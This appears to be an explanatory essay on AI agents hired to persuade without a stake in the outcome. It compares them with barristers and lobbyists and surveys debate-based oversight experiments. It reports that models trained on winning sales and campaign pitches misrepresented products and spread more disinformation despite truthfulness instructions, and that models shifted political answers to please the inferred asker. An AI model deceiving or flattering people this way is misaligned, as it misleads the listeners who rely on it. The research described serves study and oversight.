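# Persuasion for hire by AI agents that have no stake in the outcome

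## What it means to persuade for pay without a stake

Persuasion for hire means paying someone to change what other people believe, buy or decide. Copywriters, lobbyists and trial lawyers make a living from it, and AI agents have started to do the same work. These agents are programs built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and they can hold conversations and send messages with little supervision.

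In a hypothetical city, voters are about to decide a ballot measure to borrow money for a tram line. On Monday, a supporter hires an AI agent to text voters and argue for the measure. On Tuesday, an opponent hires the same agent at the same price to convince other voters that the tram is a waste of money. Only the agent's instructions have changed, and it will never ride the tram or pay the tax that funds it. The question is whether its influence is less legitimate than that of someone who wants the outcome, such as a shopkeeper on the route who knocks on doors because a tram would bring her customers.

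Those text messages involve several parties. The sponsor pays for the influence and chooses its aim. The persuader, here the agent, tries to change a belief or choice of another person, the listener. The developer trained the underlying model and sets its general rules, and the deployer put the agent to work for customers (one company can be both).

### Pay and stake

A stake is what a persuader stands to gain or lose from the outcome. A copywriter who gets a flat $500 for a leaflet about a vote on a new tram has no stake in the vote, because she gets the money whether the tram wins or loses. If the sponsor promises her another $5,000 for a win, that success fee gives her a stake because it depends on the outcome. Conviction also creates a stake, because someone who thinks trams are good for cities gets something she wants when the measure passes, even if she lives elsewhere and nobody pays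 her.

A partisan advocate wants the outcome they argue for, because they believe in it or stand to gain from it. An outcome-indifferent persuader has no stake in the outcome and would argue the other side on the same terms. Mercenary influence is paid persuasion by an outcome-indifferent persuader.

| Pay | Stake | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Yes | A lobbyist on a success fee | A sales agent that its deployer trained on which pitches won buyers |
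| Paid | No | A barrister, who argues for whoever pays | The agent in the tram campaign |
| Unpaid | Yes | The shopkeeper on the tram route | Doubtful; the nearest case is a chatbot that nudges users towards one side unasked |
| Unpaid | No | A student in a debating club who drew her side by lot | A chatbot that gives a curious voter the best case for each side |

An agent has no bank account, so "paid" in the last column means somebody pays for its work and the money goes to the deployer and the developer. The entry for a chatbot that leans toward one view is doubtful because the chatbot gains nothing when users adopt that view.

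### Three complaints

Influence is legitimate when neither the listener nor the public has a justified complaint against it. Trying to influence someone needs no justification in itself. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle, and adds that a politician who tries to win your vote is doing what politicians are supposed to do in a democracy. On that account, whether the politician's influence is legitimate depends on how they seek the vote.

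When people complain that influence wrongs the listener, they object to how the persuader influenced her. The persuader may have lied to her, hidden who was paying, played on a fear, or been indifferent to whether she had good reasons for what she ended up believing. One common account defines manipulation as this kind of indifference.

But even if every message on Monday was true and fair, Monday's sponsor might have paid for a hundred thousand conversations when the other side could afford two hundred. No single voter could say that the agent mistreated her, but the public could object that this undermines political equality, the ideal that citizens have roughly equal opportunity to influence collective decisions. The objection has much less force when people are deciding which kettle to buy.

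The remaining complaint is that the agent had no business taking part, however honest it was and however little the sponsor spent. On this view, the tram is for the city's residents to decide on, and the agent isn't one of them. Some developers have built a version of this idea into their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained its model Claude. One is that on subjects such as abortion or gun control, it is not Claude's "place to offer an opinion or to try to influence the views" of users. A footnote adds that businesses which build on the model through its programming interface need not follow these standards, as long as they keep to the company's usage policy. That exception is odd if the objection is to what kind of thing the persuader is, since being configured by a business doesn't make Claude a citizen.

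Influence can be objectionable on just one of these three grounds. For example, a volunteer who lies to people on their doorsteps wrongs them without undermining anyone's equality. So each case below is acceptable only if none of the three objections applies.

### How indifferent the agents are

The tram agent is in one sense indifferent, since nothing happens to it if the measure passes. But its sponsor has a stake, and chose the aim, the audience and perhaps which facts the agent may mention. A voter who lowers her guard because the agent has nothing to gain overlooks the sponsor's interest.

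The companies in between earn from use. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, at $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) going in and $50 per million coming out, according to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the release. The price is the same whether the tokens argue for or against the tram, so the developer has no stake in the tram, though it does have one in how much persuading goes on. The deployer is less clearly neutral. If sponsors return to agents that win, a deployer paid a flat fee this month can hope that winning will bring another next month, and that hope works like a weak success fee, as it does for human consultants.

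An "outcome-indifferent" persuader has nothing to gain from the outcome and would argue the other side on the same terms. For a person, the second condition mostly follows from the first, but for a language model it may not, because training can leave the model better at arguing one side without giving it anything to gain.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested something close to the Monday-and-Tuesday job. They asked 616 people, recruited to match the UK by sex and political affiliation, whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to maintain with one group that feminism has not gone far enough, and with another that it has gone too far. They gave it no position for a third group. A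 control group only recorded their own views. The instructions never asked the model to persuade anyone.

Compared with the control group, people who heard the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points towards it, and people who heard the "too far" version moved 0.38 points the other way. Two rival sponsors would have got very different amounts of persuasion for the same money. The model with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which is why the table includes the unpaid chatbot with a lean.

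The transcripts suggest how this happened. GPT-4o took up users' reasons in 84.8% of the "not far enough" conversations and 51.8% of the "too far" ones. The figure fell to 24.5% when it defended "too far" against someone who disagreed. It also hedged and changed the subject more often across the "too far" condition. Yet participants rated the model about equally persuasive in every condition, so they would have been poor judges of which side had the weaker advocate. The ratio deserves little weight because the study covered one topic and one model and, as the researchers concede, there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far.

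How evenly newer models treat opposing political sides depends heavily on what is measured. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked each model to argue both for and against each subject in 50 pairs drawn from opposite sides of US politics, such as Obama and Reagan. A judge model compared the paired replies for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as cherry-picking, and separately scored how much real help each reply gave. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent rhetoric and 76.3% for consistent help. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best rhetoric score among the commercial models, at 47.4%.

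Anthropic's own test gives a much more favorable result. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% for even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, against 94.9% for the model's predecessor. Part of the gain came from requests to convince the user of a position, which is the tram agent's job. The grader, another Claude model, checks whether both requests in a pair get replies of comparable depth and quality. Different models don't explain the whole gap between the two tests, since Phan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on Anthropic's public prompts, where it scored 90%. A model can put equal work into two essays and still load one with caveats. Both tests also rely on machine graders reading single replies, so neither measures whether the replies would change a reader's mind.

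Training can at least partly correct the lean. Using roughly 1,000 training prompts, Phan and colleagues raised the rhetoric score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9% to 61.5%. Developers therefore have some control over how close an agent comes to arguing both sides on the same terms.

These leans can change when the asker mentions a party, so it would be a mistake to read them as convictions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. When the asker identified as a conservative Republican, that fell to 14–43%.

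There is some evidence that models hold steadier views than the positions they argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, kept only the 145 moral and opinion questions on which each of four models gave a stable answer, and then had the models debate. The models won more often when they defended the answer they had already given, but their arguments against it scored higher for quality. The judges in both comparisons were AI models, so we can conclude less about people. When a model could pick its side, it tended to pick the one favoured by the judge's description rather than the one that matched its earlier answer, much as Törnberg and Schimmel would predict.

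An agent that finds its own evidence also introduces bias through its preferences among sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models, many of them small, pairs of texts with the same content under the names of different outlets, journals or sellers. Several models consistently favoured certain names, and instructions to ignore the source largely failed. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a subtler effect in a current model. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two names made almost no difference (0.742 and 0.721), so the model does not mark down everything attributed to CODEPINK. The rating seems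 to fall when an argument doesn't match the views expected of its source, though Loi presents this as a supported explanation and does not claim to have isolated the mechanism.

None of these researchers had trained a model to win, but a deployer who sells persuasion might well do so, and that training changes the agent's behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write competing sales pitches for real products and campaign messages for real candidates. Simulated customers and voters chose between the texts, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners and on the audience's comments. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and disinformation in its campaign messages rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. Qwen's rates rose from 0.91% to 1.27% and from 5.70% to 7.23%. These increases occurred even though the models had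 instructions to stay truthful.

These numbers are small, and in a parallel test with social media posts, Llama's disinformation fell. Still, training made at least Llama's sales pitches more appealing to human participants, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

A model trained like this does not want the sale in the way a salesman on commission does. But Cardiff University points out that YouTube's recommender system can be said to "want" you to stay on the site because it optimises for that, without assuming it has any intentions. In that sense, training an agent on results has roughly the same effect as paying a person a success fee. It moves the agent up a row in the table, and the listener cannot see that it has moved.

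### Two first answers

One quick response to the tram agent is that its indifference is good because it removes a motive to deceive. The shopkeeper loses trade if the measure fails, so she benefits from any exaggeration that moves a voter. She may also come to believe it herself, which makes her harder to correct. An agent with nothing to gain has no reason of its own to distort the truth. If a rule requires it to admit what the tram will really cost, it loses nothing by complying, so honesty rules should be easier to enforce on agents than on partisans. El and Zou's results fit this view, since deception mostly rose once training gave the models a stake in the outcome. The view assumes, however, that the sponsor's motive doesn't reach the agent through its instructions.

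The opposite view is that indifference removes the conviction that makes advocacy worth hearing. Loi argues that when people can't check a claim for themselves, it is evidence who makes it, from what position, and what they give up to do so. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax tells its audience something that the same words from an environmental group would not. Similarly, when the shopkeeper spends her evenings on doorsteps, voters learn that someone who knows the street cares enough to give up her time. If forty neighbours join her, voters also learn how widely the wish is shared. The agent's messages provide no such evidence, because the same fee would have bought the opposite messages. People who believe in a cause may also offer a wider range of reasons. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares essays from *New York Times* and *Boston Review* debates with essays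 that language models wrote on the same issues, concludes that the models flatten public debate.

Both responses could be right, because they address different complaints. The agent's lack of a motive to deceive helps answer the complaint that influence wrongs the listener, while its lack of conviction mainly strengthens the complaint about standing. Neither affects the complaint about political equality, since a rich sponsor can buy more conversations than a poor one whether or not the persuader cares about trams.

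## The barrister who argues for whoever pays

Barristers, who argue cases in the higher courts of England and Wales, are paid to argue for causes they may not believe in. In the spring of 1768 James Boswell, who had practised law in Edinburgh for less than two years, asked the writer Samuel Johnson whether a lawyer damages his own honesty by showing warmth he doesn't feel and appearing to hold an opinion he doesn't hold. Boswell recalls the conversation in *The Life of Samuel Johnson*.

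Johnson didn't think that feigning warmth for a client made a lawyer less honest. He said everybody knows that lawyers are paid to show warmth, so it deceives nobody. He added that lawyers drop the manner when they leave court, just as an acrobat paid to walk on his hands goes home on his feet. Boswell also asked about arguing for a cause one knows to be bad. Johnson answered that a lawyer doesn't know a cause is bad until the judge has decided. An argument that fails to convince the lawyer may convince the judge, in which case the lawyer was wrong about it. But Johnson said the lawyer must state the facts fairly, tell the judge no lies and give clients his real opinion of their case.

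The reply about warmth can't be quite right, because clients would have no reason to buy a paid advocate's warmth if every listener fully discounted it. Jurors presumably know that counsel is performing and still respond somewhat. But a listener who knows the arrangement can at least ask for evidence instead of trusting the tone, while a voter who mistakes the tram agent for an enthusiastic neighbour doesn't have that chance. Johnson's point about the judge is stronger, but it holds only if the judge also hears someone argue the opposite.

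### The duty to take the case

English barristers are bound by the cab-rank rule, named after the way a taxi driver at the head of a rank takes the next passenger in the queue. A self-employed barrister must accept a case from a solicitor or other professional client if it suits her experience and field. The duty applies regardless of who the client is, whether the case is privately or publicly funded, or what she thinks of the client's "character, reputation, cause, conduct, guilt or innocence", according to the wording reproduced in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023). There are exceptions. Under the Northern Irish version, for example, the barrister must be available and the fee appropriate, according to the Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice*.

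The cab-rank rule comes close to making it a barrister's professional duty to be indifferent to the outcome. Because a barrister can't pick her causes, hated clients can get a lawyer, and the public can't infer her sympathies from the fact that she represents them. The rule does much less for poor clients, since it doesn't oblige barristers to work without a proper fee.

The cab rank rule also lets a barrister tell critics that she had to take a case, unless she was free to refuse it. Happold (2021) points out in *The cab rank rule* that the rule doesn't cover cases in foreign courts. In January 2021 the London barrister David Perry agreed to prosecute pro-democracy campaigners for the Hong Kong government. Britain's foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, called this mercenary. Perry could not reply that the rule had required him to take the case, and he withdrew.

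Some barristers want more choice over which cases they take. O'Connor (2023), in *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?*, describes a declaration in which 18 barristers and many other lawyers promised not to prosecute climate activists or act for new fossil fuel projects. Solicitors who signed were free to do so, because they need not advise every prospective client, but Bar News (2023) notes that the barristers had a duty to take such work. John Flood and Morten Hviid argued in a 2013 report that the cab rank rule achieves little in practice. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, published a rebuttal that found no real disadvantages in the rule and strong support for it among judges.

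The tram agent works for both sides, as a barrister might in different cases, but no rule requires its deployer to allow this. A deployer that served only the tram's supporters would have chosen a side, and could no longer defend its work by saying that it accepts any client.

### The standard defence and its critics

The wider issue, which philosophers call role morality, is whether a job can permit, or even require, acts that would be wrong for anyone else. In *The Professionalism and Accountability of Lawyers* (1978), Murray Schwartz reduced the usual defence of advocates to two principles, which David Luban later called partisanship and non-accountability. Partisanship requires the advocate to do everything the law and professional rules allow to win for the client. Non-accountability means that an advocate who does so bears no moral responsibility for the client's aims or for the lawful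 means used to achieve them.

The second principle is the controversial one, and *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a 1962 Minnesota Supreme Court case, shows why. David Spaulding had sued over injuries from a car crash. A doctor working for the defendants found that he had an aneurysm of the aorta, a swelling that could kill him, and that the crash might have caused it. Spaulding and his own doctors didn't know. The defendants' lawyers kept quiet and settled for $6,500. The court set the settlement aside because Spaulding had been a minor, but it accepted that the lawyers had no duty to tell him while the two sides were adversaries. On the standard defence, the lawyers did nothing wrong by keeping a secret that almost anyone else would have been wrong to keep.

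Richard Wasserstrom, in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), asked what entitles lawyers to live in such a simplified moral world. If a woman wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War, for example, a friend might refuse to help, but a lawyer is expected to draft the will. Wasserstrom found this detachment easiest to accept in criminal defence. In other legal work, he argued, it makes sense only for someone very confident that the surrounding institutions will produce just results. Unlike Johnson, he doubted that lawyers can leave the role at work, since years of practice reward them for being competitive and ruthless. An AI agent has no private life, but a developer that trained a model for advocacy would need to check whether it also argued one side to users who wanted a straight answer.

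Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) argues that a lawyer who excuses a harmful act by her role has to show that the role requires the act, that the institution needs the role, and that the institution is good enough to justify what it needs. The excuse is only as strong as the weakest of these claims. It is strong in criminal defence because the accused faces the power of the state, and zealous defenders help to keep that power in check. For civil disputes Luban found only a modest justification, that the adversary system is no worse than the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. That may be reason enough to keep the system, but it can't excuse a lawyer who does serious harm to an innocent opponent.

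Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), tested the defence by applying it to Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson executed criminals for the monarchy, guillotined Louis XVI for the Revolution, and then guillotined revolutionaries for the factions that had defeated them. Applbaum gives him the arguments that lawyers use: other people decide who is guilty, society needs someone to do the work, he does it skilfully and without malice, and there would be chaos if every official followed his private judgment. If these arguments don't excuse killing innocent people during the Terror, lawyers can't rely on them alone either. Applbaum also rejected the idea that a role can change what an act is. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false has deceived it, even if her profession calls this advocacy. This counts against Johnson's reply to Boswell that a lawyer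 who is paid to show warmth for a client isn't really pretending.

Sanson is the purest case of indifference, and he shows that a willingness to serve every side on the same terms doesn't justify the service. But Sanson carried out decisions that were already final, whereas an advocate offers arguments that someone else can reject. The comparison therefore counts most against a persuader when the listener is poorly placed to reject the arguments.

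Charles Fried defended the standard view in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), arguing that a lawyer may favour her client over strangers just as people may favour their friends. This doesn't seem to justify the tram agent's work, since the agent works for its client's opponent the next day. Stephen Pepper made a better argument in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986). People need lawyers to use the law, so if lawyers turned away every lawful aim they disliked, citizens' rights would depend on lawyers' private morals. The worry is greater when a handful of developers decide what most AI agents will do, because one company's refusal can affect millions of people. But a citizen who can't hire a persuasion agent can still knock on doors, while a defendant without a lawyer may have no effective way to use her rights. Pepper's argument therefore gives developers a reason to treat opposing sponsors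 alike, but only a weak reason to serve them at all.

### What the court supplies

Most of these defences rely on features of the courtroom. A barrister faces an opponent who hears every word and can answer it. A judge or jury must weigh both sides and has time to do so. The advocate also owes duties of candour. In England, she may not mislead the court and must point out legal authorities that count against her own client. The ACT Government publishes rules for barristers in Canberra that include separate parts on duties to the opponent and the integrity of hearings. Everyone in the courtroom also knows which side each advocate represents.

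The tram agent has no opponent in its conversations with voters. Its sponsor's rivals can't see these private conversations, so they can't correct a misleading figure about construction costs. The rivals hire the same agent on Tuesday, but to text other voters, so each voter hears only one side.

The voter has to judge the case herself, and nobody makes her hear the other side before she votes. She can question the agent, which she couldn't do with a leaflet, but its answers come from the party she is supposed to be judging.

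Instructing an agent to be truthful does not guarantee that it will be. The models in El and Zou's experiments misrepresented products despite such instructions. A barrister who misleads a court risks her career, but an agent has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the sponsor, the deployer or the developer.

A known role is the easiest of the courtroom's protections to copy, because the agent can simply announce it. For Johnson's reply to hold, the agent must tell the voter that it is an AI, who is paying it, and that it would argue the opposite for another customer. Even then, she has only this one protection, while Johnson also relied on the judge and the duty of honesty.

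Schwartz similarly limited the two principles to advocates before a tribunal. He thought that lawyers who negotiate or give advice, with no impartial judge present, should be morally accountable for what they help clients do. An AI persuader outside court is closer to Schwartz's negotiator than to a barrister.

### Why two advocates can find more than one neutral investigator

All this assumes that a judge learns more from two hired opponents than from one fair-minded investigator. *Advocates*, by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), offers a reason why she might. *Sequential Advocacy*, by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), restates the 1999 model, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

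Suppose the tram now exists, and the city council can extend the line, cut the service or leave it alone. There may be evidence for extending and, independently, evidence for cutting. If the council sees evidence for only one of these changes, it makes that change. If it sees both kinds or neither, it leaves the service alone. Searching for evidence on one side costs an investigator $24 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time. Investigators can't forge or hide evidence. But the council can't prove to a court how hard anyone searched or what they found, so a contract can tie pay only to the council's decision.

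A flat fee gives a self-interested investigator no reason to search. The council therefore offers one neutral investigator a bonus if the council changes the service in either direction.

| Sides she searches | Chance of the bonus | Net gain with a $100 bonus | Net gain with a $300 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One | 40% | $16 | $96 |
| Both | 48% | $0 | $96 |

With a $100 bonus she searches one side and stops. If the first search found nothing, a second could still earn her the bonus, which adds 24 percentage points to her chance of getting it (60% × 40%). But if the first search succeeded, a second success cancels it and the council leaves the service alone, which takes away 16 points (40% × 40%). She would spend $24 to gain 8 points, worth $8. The bonus has to reach $300 before a second search is worthwhile, and the council then expects to pay $144 (48% of $300)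 for $48 worth of effort.

Now suppose the council hires two advocates and promises each $100 if the decision goes her way. An advocate who searches wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time (40% × 60%). Her expected pay is $24, just enough to cover her effort. The council gets both searches for an expected $48, a third of what the neutral investigator costs. It pays less because neither advocate has to look for evidence that would cancel out her own.

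More generally, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, each advocate needs a bonus of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] and the neutral investigator needs *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. Once *x* reaches one half, no bonus will make the neutral investigator search both sides. At 60%, for example, she has a 60% chance of payment if she searches one side and a 48% chance if she searches both.

The model is a weaker defence of the barrister than it may seem, because its advocates work for success fees and so have a stake in the outcome. A barrister on an ordinary fee earns the same whether she wins or loses, so she needs another reason to make an effort, such as professional pride or the hope of more work. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that can also reward information. It finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones, which is an argument for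 the shopkeeper.

A stake can also reduce an advocate's effort. Suppose evidence for extending the line turns up early. The advocate for cuts can now win at most an unchanged service, which earns her nothing, so she stops looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the council can fix this by paying her for an unchanged service too, but then it will sometimes reward an advocate who did nothing. Their cheaper solution is to have the two sides search in turn, though this slows the decision. With these numbers, once the first side has found something, the council promises the second advocate $60 if the service stays unchanged. Her 40% chance of finding an answer is then worth the $24 that searching costs her.

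### If the agent needs no reward

A language model doesn't need $300 to look at the other side of a question. If the council can instruct one agent to search both sides equally hard, the argument based on the cost of motivating people no longer applies. A similar problem may arise with the deployer, who pays for the computing power that searching uses. A deployer on a flat fee saves money if its agent stops early, and the council can't easily tell. But software can record every search, and if the council can trust that record, it can pay for the work directly. The economic model assumes this is impossible with people.

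Opponents are also useful because they can reveal what the other side hides. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which interested parties already have the information and can hide it but can't fake it. A sophisticated listener understands their motives and treats silence as a bad sign, but an unsophisticated listener learns only what somebody tells her, so she benefits from having several parties with conflicting interests. This argument applies fully even when effort is no burden to the agent. If the tram's sponsor tells the agent not to mention cost overruns, the voter needs someone else to bring them up.

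*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* models an arbitrator who decides better by hearing two self-interested parties than by investigating herself, even when she is on average as well informed as they are. This is because each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last. One way to see why is that a party's silence reveals more when the arbitrator is surer that the party knows the answer. A voter can infer anything from silence in this way only if she knows who is behind the messages and what they know.

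The council in the example wants both sides searched, so it could probably replace its two advocates with one well-instructed agent. The tram's sponsor doesn't want that, and cheap agent labor won't make it willing to pay for the other side's evidence.

### Two assigned debaters against one adviser

Several experiments have tested whether an opponent helps the listener. Most come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers assign an AI model one of two answers to defend, whether or not it is correct, and a judge decides between them. In a debate, a second model defends the other answer, while in a "consultancy" the judge hears and questions a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the consultancy judge.

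Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges couldn't. The models could support their claims with quotations that software checked against the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with two debaters. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. A single adviser helped people even though it defended the wrong answer half the time, perhaps partly because its quotations were checked.

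The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade. In debates, this made AI judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. But when judges heard from only one adviser, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. Whether a more skilled persuader helps a listener may therefore depend on whether she also hears from its opponent.

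Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It reliably beat judges who answered without help only where the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. The researchers warn that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. That setup is still a fairly realistic model of persuasion for hire, since the sponsor picks the side and may well pick the wrong one.

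Kenton and colleagues also let the lone adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges were just as convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. This casts some doubt on the view that advocacy is safer to hear when the adviser believes it. An adviser that argues only for what it believes will help listeners if it is usually right, but its sincerity doesn't help them notice when it is wrong.

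Debate also did better on controversial questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately with two debaters than with one adviser. Human judges got 70.1% right after a debate.

The most recent human experiment favours debate over a single adviser, but less clearly than its headline result suggests. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and split them among five conditions. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate.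 Among those with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance, though the adviser did make them more confident. But the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not high for a choice between two answers.

Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate together added nothing. These results are mildly encouraging for elections, which also combine separate judgments, provided voters have heard both sides.

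AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A voter who asks her own AI assistant to weigh the two campaigns can't assume that hearing both will make its verdict more accurate.

A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that on coding and logic tasks one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average when two advisers worked through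 their disagreements together than when the advisers debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

Speaking order can also matter. In their 2025 debates on moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured whichever model spoke second in each round. Courts have rules about who speaks last, but in a text campaign the last word may go to the sponsor who buys messages on the eve of the vote.

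Apart from those 2025 debates, these experiments used questions with a right answer. Their results apply to what the tram will cost or how many people will ride it, and much less to whether the city should care more about commuters or taxpayers. On the factual questions, they support the barrister's defenders. In the human trials of 2024 and 2026, both debaters were AI models defending assigned answers. Neither had a stake in the outcome or needed to believe its answer, and people still judged better after hearing them.

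The tram voters don't get that benefit, because Monday's and Tuesday's messages go to different people. The deployer could easily change this by attaching a short critique from an independent agent to every message it sends. A sponsor who is paying to win has little reason to ask for one, so the deployer would have to make it a condition of the job.

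## The lobbyist for hire and Trist v. Child

Lobbyists are paid to persuade officials. Like barristers, they argue for clients, but usually with no opponent present and no judge to decide who had the better case, so their work is more like the tram agent's. American courts once treated paid lobbying as wrong in itself. The best-known example is *Trist v. Child*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in March 1875, though it is usually cited as a case of 1874.

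Nicholas Trist negotiated the treaty that ended the war between the United States and Mexico in 1848. Nearly twenty years later the government still hadn't recognised his claim to be paid for it, so he hired Linus Child, a Boston lawyer, to take the claim to Congress. Child's only fee would be a quarter of whatever Congress granted. He presented a petition but died before Congress acted, and his son carried on. In April 1871 Congress granted $14,559. Trist refused to pay the quarter, so the son sued, and a lower court ordered Trist to pay $3,639 with interest. The Supreme Court reversed that order and held that the contract was void, so the son got nothing, even for the work on the petition.

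The Court objected to how the Childs had gone about the job, though both had good reputations and nobody tried to prove that they had bribed anyone. They had called on members of Congress to ask for support, and in one letter the son urged Trist to get his friends to write to any member they could. The son wrote that a simple request might win a member's vote, "he not caring anything about it".

### What Child could sell

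Justice Noah Swayne, who wrote the opinion, saw nothing wrong with paying someone to draft a petition, collect facts and testimony, or present arguments to a committee. He wrote that such services, like a lawyer's work in court, are "intended to reach only the reason of those sought to be influenced". But Child had also sold personal solicitation, which Swayne described as selling influence to get a private claim paid "without reference to its merits". Because one fee covered both kinds of work, Child's side could not collect any of it.

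Swayne worried partly that few people notice a bill that benefits one person. An agent can privately give his account of the facts to the members who are supposed to investigate, and they then vouch for it. Swayne accepted that this does no harm if the agent is truthful, but if he isn't, nobody is well placed to catch him. The tram agent's private messages have the same problem.

Yet Trist's friends could lawfully ask a congressman for his vote, as Child did, if nobody paid them. "The taint lies in the stipulation for pay," Swayne wrote. One of his reasons was that money tempts an agent to cheat, which has little force against an AI agent that gains nothing from its fee. He also thought it shameful for people to "make market of themselves", and the tram agent is for sale to anyone. But software has no civic virtue to lose, so if this reason applies to AI persuasion, the shame falls on the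 sponsor and the deployer.

The distinction between argument and solicitation carries over more easily. An agent that sends a legislator's office a costed case for the tram is making an argument, as a petition drafter did. Spending weeks befriending a junior aide before asking for a favour is solicitation, which is what the Childs did.

### Marshall's secret agents

The U.S. Supreme Court had dealt with a more brazen scheme about twenty years earlier, in *Marshall v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad Company* (1853). The railroad wanted a right of way across Virginia to the Ohio River. In 1846 Alexander Marshall, an experienced lobbyist, offered to fill Richmond with respectable agents who would lobby legislators without revealing who had sent them. He proposed that the railroad pay them only if they succeeded: "Give them nothing if they fail—endow them richly if they succeed."

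Marshall asked for a fund of at least $50,000 and was frank about its purpose. In effect, he proposed to pay people with no particular interest in a railroad so that they would have a stake in the outcome. He knew one candidate, Charles Hunton, a former president of the state senate who was not rich and had a large family. Marshall said Hunton would spend the winter in Richmond and do good service for his expenses and a $1,000 success fee. For $2,000, enough to pay off all his debts, Hunton would work as hard as he could.

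The legislature passed a law that Marshall had opposed. He sued for the $50,000 anyway and lost. Justice Robert Grier wrote that large success fees lead to improper methods, because the agent soon comes to believe that any method is proper if it pays him so well.

Grier's other objection was to the secrecy. Legislators trust advice more, and examine it less closely, when they think it comes from disinterested people, so a hired advocate must disclose that he is hired. Marshall instead planned to give his land near the proposed track as his "ostensible reason" for taking part, using a real interest to hide a much larger one.

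An AI agent that truthfully told a legislator it had nothing to gain could make her less wary in the same way, unless it also named its sponsor.

### From banning the sale to banning the stake

Most American states now allow people to be paid for personal solicitation but forbid making the payment depend on the result. As of May 2023, only Louisiana, Missouri, New Hampshire and Wyoming had no ban on success fees for lobbying, according to the LobbyComply Blog. California's ban, in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Contingency Fees Prohibition*, covers any payment that depends "to any degree" on the outcome. Ohio's lobbyists must be paid for their efforts whether or not the client wins, according to the Joint Legislative Ethics Committee's *Contingency Fees Prohibited*. No general federal statute bans success fees for lobbying Congress, as AALEP's *Regulating Lobbying Contingency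 or Success Fees* explains, but courts have a long record of refusing to enforce them.

| Arrangement | *Trist v. Child* | Most states today |
|---|---|---|
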